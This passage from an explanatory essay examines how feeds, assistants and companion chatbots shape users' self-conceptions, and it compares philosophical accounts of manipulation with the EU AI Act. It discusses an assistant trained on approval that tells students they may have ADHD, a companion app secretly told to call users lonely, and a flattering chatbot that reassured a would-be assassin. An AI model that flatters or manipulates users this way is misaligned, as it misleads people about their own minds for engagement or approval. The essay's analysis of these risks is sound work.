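Brown proposes giving users more control over their feeds. Platforms could ask users what they want to see, let them choose ranking software made by other organisations, or let them tell the recommender in ordinary language what to change. The student could then ask for fewer ADHD videos during exams, even if they would still watch every one that appeared.

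Platforms should also explain why a feed shows particular content, because users draw conclusions about themselves from it even without an explanation. In Brown's hypothetical example, Farah, a progressive Muslim in London, keeps seeing content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and reduces contact with her conservative relatives. But the recommender may have selected the content because of where she lives. Telling her that "users like you" watched it would not help unless she was also told how those users were like her.

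One practical objection is that many users ignore the controls platforms already offer, though Brown replies that they might use better ones. Another is that the most sophisticated recommenders are hard to explain, and an explanation produced afterwards may not show how the system made its choice.

Control could also prevent self-discovery, as it might have for House. Brown proposes telling users that they often engage with content popular with a certain group, and asking whether they want more. But this turns an unstated classification into something close to a stated label. In the restaurant experiment, students who thought an ad reflected their browsing drew conclusions about their own tastes. Telling someone that they watch what people with ADHD watch could have a similar effect, whether or not they have it. Saying "you finished three videos about distraction" would probably be safer,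 although House might have learned less from it.

### Having a word for an experience

New categories can improve people's feeds and also help them understand themselves. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that people are harmed when society lacks a concept they need to make sense of their own experience. One of her examples is Wendy Sanford, an American woman who became depressed after her son was born in the 1960s. She and her husband blamed her for it until she learned from a discussion at a women's health workshop that other women had the same experience, which we now call postnatal depression.

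Fricker calls a missing concept an injustice when it is missing because the people who need it have had too little say in how society describes things. If doctors haven't discovered a condition yet, the people who have it are unlucky rather than wronged, but they still can't explain what is happening to them.

People can't ask for a concept they have never heard of, which is another reason not to rely only on their earlier preferences. Software can help supply the missing understanding. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes women who used tracking apps to record symptoms of endometriosis, a painful and underdiagnosed condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The records helped them and their doctors reach a diagnosis.

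But feeling that a concept fits doesn't show that it does. Sanford's workshop took about 45 minutes, not much longer than the Toronto workshop that left healthy students more open to the idea that they had ADHD, and both might have felt like a discovery. The test is whether the concept explains the person's experience better than the alternatives do, and symptom records can help to check that.

### Chatbots as co-authors of a life story

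People also understand themselves through stories about their lives, which they work out partly in conversation. Osler argues that chatbots can take part in this. If someone describes a difficult conversation at work and the chatbot calls them brave, they may come to see themselves as brave, which they had not considered before. This could help people who are lonely or fear judgment.

Osler has two opposite worries. One is narrative deference, the philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term for giving someone else authority over an important part of one's own story. People may defer to a chatbot because it seems impartial, although it has learned biases from its training data. The other worry is that users may have too much control over their story, because a chatbot that agrees with everything never challenges it. Osler's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested at Windsor Castle in 2021 after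 setting out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his AI companion had reassured him of his abilities. He was later diagnosed with psychosis.

Stored records can also create conflict between selves. Osler cites the philosopher Anna Bortolan, who suggests that digital records can help people keep a stable sense of self during depression. A mood tracker, for instance, could show someone that earlier episodes passed. But Osler adds that years of records from a depressed period could make it harder for someone who has recovered to see themselves as happy. An assistant with a long memory could have either effect.

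*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when AI rewrites part of their story. In summer 2024, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person using cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique that replaces harsh interpretations with more constructive ones. Participants rated their own text and then the rewritten one on five-point scales.

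| Rating | Average change |
|---|---|
| True to my current self | −1.29 |
| True to the self I aspire to be | +0.61 |
| Feels like my own text | −1.93 |

Negative emotions also fell by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale. Some participants found the rewritten text motivating, while others felt the AI was putting words in their mouths. One deleted the word "commit" because they weren't confident enough to say it. Another said the positive tone made their "dark side seem even darker".

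The fall in ownership is unsurprising, since participants had written the first version themselves, and a friend's rewrite might have had the same effect. Without a comparison group, the study also can't show that the reframing reduced negative emotions, which may fade anyway after people write about something stressful. It measured how people felt about a text, not whether they came to see themselves differently.

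Still, the ratings show why asking whether a text is "authentic" can be ambiguous, since the same text can be less true to who someone is and closer to who they want to be. The AI's version may also have influenced what participants aspired to, in which case their later ratings would partly reflect its suggestions. Researchers could check this by asking people to describe who they want to be before they read the rewritten text, and again a few weeks later.

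## Which of these influences count as manipulation

Teachers, friends and doctors all change how people see themselves, and few people would call most of that influence manipulation. Manipulation usually means influence somewhere between giving a person good reasons and forcing them. Philosophers disagree about what else it involves, and on some accounts no feed or assistant could manipulate anyone by itself.

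Six cases, most of them adapted from earlier sections, bring out the differences:

- Clinician: a clinician correctly tells a woman of forty that she has ADHD and explains the evidence.
- Feed: a student's feed fills with ADHD videos because they hold the student's attention. Nobody at the company chose the topic.
- Assistant: an assistant suggests ADHD to a student who doesn't have it, because users rated such answers well during training.
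- Thinking partner: an assistant with instructions to stay neutral makes someone value success more for a short time, and neither the person nor the developer notices.
- Companion app: a company secretly instructs its chatbot to describe users as lonely, whether or not they are, so that they keep using it.
- Nocebo lesson: a lecturer openly explains how expectations can lead healthy people to see symptoms in themselves, hoping that fewer of them will diagnose themselves.

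### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) argues that manipulation is, at its core, hidden influence. It counts an influence as hidden if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their 2019 paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They also require the manipulator to act intentionally.

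The companion app fits this definition well, since the company hides its instruction and exploits its users' need for companionship. The clinician and the lecturer don't fit it, because they hide nothing. The feed is harder to classify. Few users can find out why a particular clip appeared, and the company intends them to keep watching, but it doesn't intend them to conclude that they have ADHD. On this account, the company could manipulate the student into watching without manipulating them into seeing themselves differently.

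### Influence that corrupts reasoning

Other philosophers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this description covers very little. A student who watches fifty ADHD videos and decides they have the condition has reasoned about it, even if badly.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle gives a better account of manipulation. He argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

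Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred because the ideals that count are the manipulator's own. A video creator who tells viewers that losing keys is a sign of ADHD manipulates them if the creator knows this is false, but only misinforms them if the creator sincerely believes it.

In 2025, Noggle proposed a broader account, in which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, as before, or a choice that goes against the person's better judgment. Someone who keeps scrolling at two in the morning while thinking they should sleep makes the second kind of mistake. Noggle added this second kind to cover pressure, such as nagging, which often involves no trickery. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026),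 acknowledges that this explanation of pressure may not convince everyone.

Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. They intentionally interfere with the person's attempts to respond to their reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. For example, a lonely user may have good reason to talk about a bad day, but a companion app could still manipulate them into talking by making them think nobody else would listen.

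### Indifference to reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), Michael Klenk called manipulation careless influence. He later replaced the word "careless" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan carefully. On what he now calls the indifference view, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without regard to whether it shows that person a reason to do so.

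Klenk's example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They don't choose the story for its truth or relevance, but unlike liars, they needn't want anyone to believe something false. Similarly, a recommender picks an ADHD clip because it is predicted to hold the viewer's attention, whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch it.

On this account, whether software is manipulative depends on what explains its choice of method, so software isn't manipulative just because it has no concern for anything. A map application recommends a route because it is short, which is also a reason for the driver to take it. An assistant trained on approval falls somewhere between the map application and clear manipulation. Users sometimes approve of an answer because it gives them good reasons, and training then favours good reasons too. The case for calling the assistant indifferent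 is therefore strongest where users can't judge the answer, as when they ask what is wrong with them.

### Manipulation without a definition

Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that no list of conditions can define manipulation. In his view, the clearest cases involve operating a person as if they were a mechanism, and other influences resemble these cases to varying degrees. An influence resembles them more if it exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has effects the person doesn't want or departs from what people expect in the situation.

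Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. On his account, someone who calms another person's insecurities by non-rational means to keep a conversation going smoothly is manipulating them. Much of an assistant's everyday reassurance would then be manipulation too, and calling it that would no longer be a criticism. This is a serious drawback, because most people who ask whether an assistant manipulates its users want to know whether it is doing something wrong.

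Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation. In a 2025 book, he proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

### The verdicts

The table applies the accounts to the six cases. The 1996 account and Renzo's share a column because under both, an influence is manipulation only if someone is trying to lead the person astray.

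| Case | Hidden influence | Noggle (1996) and Renzo | Noggle (2025) | Klenk | Resemblance to clear cases (Cohen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | No | No | No | No | Very weak |
| Feed | Perhaps, over viewing | No | If people watch against their better judgment | Yes, over viewing | Moderate |
| Assistant | No, without intent | No | Yes, if users approve because they are mistaken | Yes | Moderate |
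| Thinking partner | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Weak |
| Companion app | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Strong |
| Nocebo lesson | No | No | No | No | Weak |

These verdicts are interpretations, since none of the philosophers discussed these six cases. The accounts give the same verdict on the clinician, the lecturer and the companion app. They differ mainly on the feed and the assistant, which are the two most common of the three kinds of software.

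The lesson would look more like manipulation if the lecturer hid its purpose. The Toronto researchers hid their purpose for a week, but the lesson exploited no weakness, so even that version is far from a clear case of manipulation.

The cases also differ in whether the company benefits from changing how users see themselves. For the feed, the change is a side effect, because the company earns as much from a viewer who watches out of curiosity. The companion app's makers need users to believe they are lonely, because that belief keeps them using the app. The assistant is closer to the companion app, because training rewards the sentence that tells the student they may have ADHD. So even if both the feed and the assistant manipulate people, the assistant does it by changing how they see themselves.

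### Four marks for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out to describe manipulation by software whose designers never intended it. The paper identifies four features that a definition might use, but does not settle on one definition.

The first of these, an incentive, exists if influencing people would increase the system's reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. For a recommender trained on long-term viewing, part of it might be:

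videos shown → student's self-conception → later viewing → reward

The system has an incentive to change the student's self-conception because its choices can affect that self-conception and, through it, the system's reward. The system may still not act on this incentive if it has too little data or training to discover the strategy. A model can also pick up manipulative phrases without any such incentive, by imitating text from the internet.

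A system has intent here if it makes sense to see it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about whether software has a mind. One test they discuss, by Henry Ashton, has four conditions: the system has alternatives, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The assistant meets the first condition because it could have asked about sleep instead. In training, it observes approval but usually not whether the user now believes they have ADHD, so by this test it might intend the approval without intending the belief.

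Another test would be to retrain the assistant with raters who reward it for asking about sleep and exams before it mentions any condition. If it then suggested ADHD less readily, its earlier suggestions were probably a response to raters' approval. That would be some evidence of intent, although simple habit formation would explain it almost as well.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable way to measure it, because users misunderstand how software works, and asking whether an assistant influenced them can prompt them to say yes. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues consider, a system harms a person if that person would have been better off overall had the system not acted. Applying this definition requires a baseline for how the person would otherwise have fared, which is hard to establish.

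| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | None needed | To inform | No | Unlikely |
| Feed | Yes, if trained on long-term viewing | Unclear | Yes | Depends on the viewer |
| Assistant | Yes | Unclear | Mostly | Likely if the user acts on it |
| Thinking partner | None known | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Companion app | The company's | The company's | Yes | Likely |
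| Nocebo lesson | The lecturer's | To correct a false belief | No | To people with undiagnosed ADHD |

Counting marks is a poor way to identify manipulation. The lecturer has three of the four: an aim of changing people's beliefs, a plan for doing so, and a lesson that could harm a few of them. The thinking partner has only one clear mark, but neither is a convincing case of manipulation. The marks are more useful for deciding what to fix. Changing the training rewards could help with the assistant, but not with the thinking partner, which had no bad incentive to remove.

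### Whether software can manipulate without intending to

People can manipulate others without consciously planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her too little attention. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty and seem to be an attempt to do so, though Joan never consciously intends it. Another philosopher, Marcia Baron, thinks that trying to get one's way while being reckless about how is enough to count as manipulation.

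These examples show only that manipulation doesn't need a conscious intention. Joan presumably has a motive she hasn't admitted to herself, but a recommender may have no motive at all. Some philosophers therefore say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence only resembles manipulation.

Others look to the people who built the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system can have an intention to manipulate based on its designer's intention, and suggests that foreseeable harm might also be enough, as in negligence law. The designer's intention is enough to decide whether the companion app manipulates its users, but not whether the feed or the assistant does. The feed's designers wanted people to keep watching, and the assistant's designers wanted people to get answers they liked.

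Foreseeability is a more useful criterion. Suppose a company discovers in testing that approval training has doubled how often its assistant suggests ADHD to students who merely sleep badly. If the company releases the assistant anyway, it is reckless in Baron's sense, whereas if it never ran the test, it may be negligent. But the student gets the same answer for the same reason in both cases, so it would be odd to call the answer manipulative only if the company knew the test results.

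Whether an influence is manipulative and how much the company is to blame are better treated as separate questions. The first depends on how the influence works on the person and why the system came to use it, and Klenk's account works better here than accounts that require intent. Blame depends on what the company knew or should have checked. Someone who reserves the word "manipulation" for intentional acts can still accept both answers, but would need another word for what the assistant does.

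### Whether telling people is enough

Manipulation is not always hidden, so disclosure will not always end it. A teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, and neither does a relative who guilt-trips someone. The companion app could tell users that it encourages them to stay and still make them feel too lonely to leave. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) make the same point in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* and conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but can mislead.

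Susser and colleagues could reply that the nagging teenager applies pressure, which is a different wrong from manipulation. That would narrow their account, but it would still be useful for feeds, which work mainly by selecting what people see and rarely by pressuring them.

Disclosure also has to help users evaluate the specific answer they get. Knowing that an assistant learned from users' ratings doesn't help the student judge whether this answer is distorted. In the mathematical model of delusional spirals, users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them still fell into these spirals, though less often. The student would learn more if the assistant mentioned other explanations, such as poor sleep, because that would provide the better reasons the original answer lacked.

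The thinking partner's developers could have warned people that a conversation might change which values seem most important, but they couldn't have said in which direction until someone ran the experiment. That is a reason to run such tests, but not a reason to call the shift manipulation.

### Whether true statements can manipulate

A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. Both statements give the same information, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation after hearing the first. The surgeon has to mention one figure first, so defenders of such nudges conclude that choosing the more persuasive one can't be manipulative.

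The encyclopedia entry answers with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival off just before the doors close. Similarly, a recommender must put some video first, but that doesn't by itself justify any particular way of choosing it.

True statements can mislead, as when an assistant mentions only the common experiences that fit a student's suspicion of ADHD. The companion app can also manipulate with the truth when it tells users they are lonely, because some of them are. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes manipulators as treating reasons as levers, using bad ones as readily as good ones if they work. By that description, the app treats lonely and sociable users alike. It would tell both that they are lonely, so it is right about the lonely users only by luck.

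The clinician's diagnosis is different because it depends on the evidence. If the forty-year-old woman had described being happy at school and sleeping badly only recently, the clinician would have told her something else. A practical way to check an assistant is to present the same complaint twice, once with facts that point toward a condition and once with facts that point away from it, and see whether the answer changes. An assistant that suggests ADHD both times is not responding to reasons, even if it is sometimes right.

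### Whether manipulation has to harm anyone

Few philosophers think that an influence stops being manipulative because it benefits the person influenced. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a guilt trip to stop her. She is better off, and the friend may have done the right thing, but it would still have been better to persuade her honestly if that had been possible. Similarly, a lecturer who falsely told students that adult ADHD doesn't exist might prevent many mistaken self-diagnoses, but would still have manipulated the students.

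If harm isn't what makes manipulation wrong, the usual alternative explanation is that it reduces autonomy, the ability to run one's own life. Klenk and Jeff Hancock, replying to Susser and colleagues in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They think researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation usually leaves the choice with its target, and that people often have no reason to reject being manipulated, as in courtship.

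Their objection is a useful warning against inferring harm from the word "manipulation" alone. But false beliefs can hinder a person's goals even if the person remains free to choose. The student who wants to become a historian and gives up long books because of a mistaken self-diagnosis is still making their own decisions, but the mistake makes those decisions worse. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. If so, the question about the assistant would be whether people have a right not to be misled about their own minds. That right seems at least as plausible as a right not to be misled about a used car.

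Harm is therefore a poor test for identifying manipulation, but a good one for deciding which cases a government should punish.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes that approach. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. Someone sells it, puts it into service or uses it in the EU.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
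3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding. They are still the most detailed official reading of the law so far.

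The guidelines are close to Klenk on intent, since they cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. One of their examples, a system that learns to game human feedback with manipulative techniques, describes the assistant almost exactly. The guidelines exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. A company that trains on approval, knows the risk and takes no precautions would find it hard to call the result incidental.

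Disclosure is not a complete defence either. Recital 29 of the Act, part of its explanatory text, counts techniques that people notice but can't resist as manipulative, and under the guidelines, disclosure may not prevent manipulation. The guidelines also cite a European court ruling that accurate information can mislead. But they allow an AI system to teach a language with subliminal techniques if users understand that it does so and freely agree.

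The main limit on the Article 5 ban is its harm requirement. In the guidelines' examples, the ban could apply to a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour, but it doesn't apply to one that uses a humanlike design to keep users more engaged without causing serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The companion app in the six cases could resemble either one, depending on what happens to its users. If most of them stay an extra ten minutes a day and feel slightly worse, the app is probably legal under Article 5. But *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that small losses of time can add up to years of mindless scrolling, and the guidelines do take cumulative effects into account.

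Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies even when people can still make informed decisions, so a case about a fifteen-year-old's feed would be easier to bring than one about an adult's. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the ban could protect someone who has ADHD but not someone who only thinks they do. The guidelines exclude loneliness from this ban because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

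The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for both bans is high and partly subjective. The Forum also found that, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. Consumer law may be easier to use because it does not require significant harm. A company that misled people about how lonely they were to get them to renew a subscription could breach it, even if their only loss was the subscription fee.

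### Whether a changed self-conception counts as harm

Article 5 requires a decision that the person wouldn't otherwise have made, so a changed self-conception is not by itself a harm under it. Believing that one has ADHD, for example, is not a decision. The guidelines mention distorted opinions and beliefs, but as part of how a person's decision-making goes wrong.

The belief could still matter if it led the student to make a harmful decision, such as taking medication they don't need or dropping out of a degree. It could also matter if it damaged their mental health, for example if they became depressed because they thought they would never be able to concentrate. The guidelines recognise psychological harm, which they say can build up slowly and is hard to measure.

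To decide whether a harm is significant, authorities would consider its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. A mistaken self-diagnosis would probably not qualify if it faded within weeks or one appointment corrected it, but it might if it shaped a student's choices for years. The shift in values caused by the thinking partner had mostly disappeared by the next task, so it would not qualify even if millions of people experienced it. The guidelines require a material and significant effect on individuals in every case.

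Authorities would also need evidence that the assistant's technique is likely to change students' behaviour, though they wouldn't have to prove that it changed a particular student's. A trial like the one across 60 universities described earlier could provide this evidence. A company would probably argue that the student's friends, videos or sleepless nights were responsible, and the guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that a company couldn't reasonably foresee or control.

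This is a sensible limit for a ban with such large fines. A law against changing people's self-conceptions would make most education illegal. But a person can be wrong about who they are for a long time without making any decision that a court would call harmful. The limit leaves out such cases, even though they matter to the people concerned.

### The code of practice and company rules

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have further duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them, which the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe as voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones.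 ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that developers must work out scenarios for how each risk could arise in the real world and reduce any risk they judge unacceptable.

The code covers risks to society from a whole model, so it wouldn't prohibit any single answer, and one student's mistaken belief is too small to count. If a popular model suggested to millions of people without ADHD that they had it, its developer would have good reason to include this among its scenarios. The code could therefore apply to the thinking partner, which Article 5 does not, but only if the developer chose to treat a slight shift across many users as a systemic risk.

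Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, restricts what customers may do with Claude. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Psychological Manipulation and Harmful Content* summarises one of its rules as a ban on creating psychologically or emotionally harmful content, and says that customers who break the policy can lose access. ConductAtlas says this rule directly mirrors Article 5(1)(a), but the rule covers harmful content, while Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques that distort decisions. For example, a truthful remark about a user's loneliness might be harmless as content and still be part of a manipulative technique.

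| Case | Article 5 | Code of practice | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | No | No | No |
| Feed | Only if significant harm is likely | No | No |
| Assistant | Possibly, if significant harm is likely | If the effect is widespread | No |
| Thinking partner | No | Perhaps, if widespread | No |
| Companion app | Yes, if significant harm is likely | If the effect is widespread | Probably, if it uses Claude |
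| Nocebo lesson | No | No | No |

The usage policy doesn't cover the assistant because nobody is misusing it. The problem comes from training, which is the developer's job. A rule for that case would have to govern either how the developer rewards answers about the user or how the assistant behaves.

The scheme in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations comes closer because it counts a user's false belief about their own condition as a loss even if the user never acts on it. The scheme is a research tool and prohibits nothing, but it shows that a company can check for distorted self-conceptions without first proving intent, concealment or significant harm.
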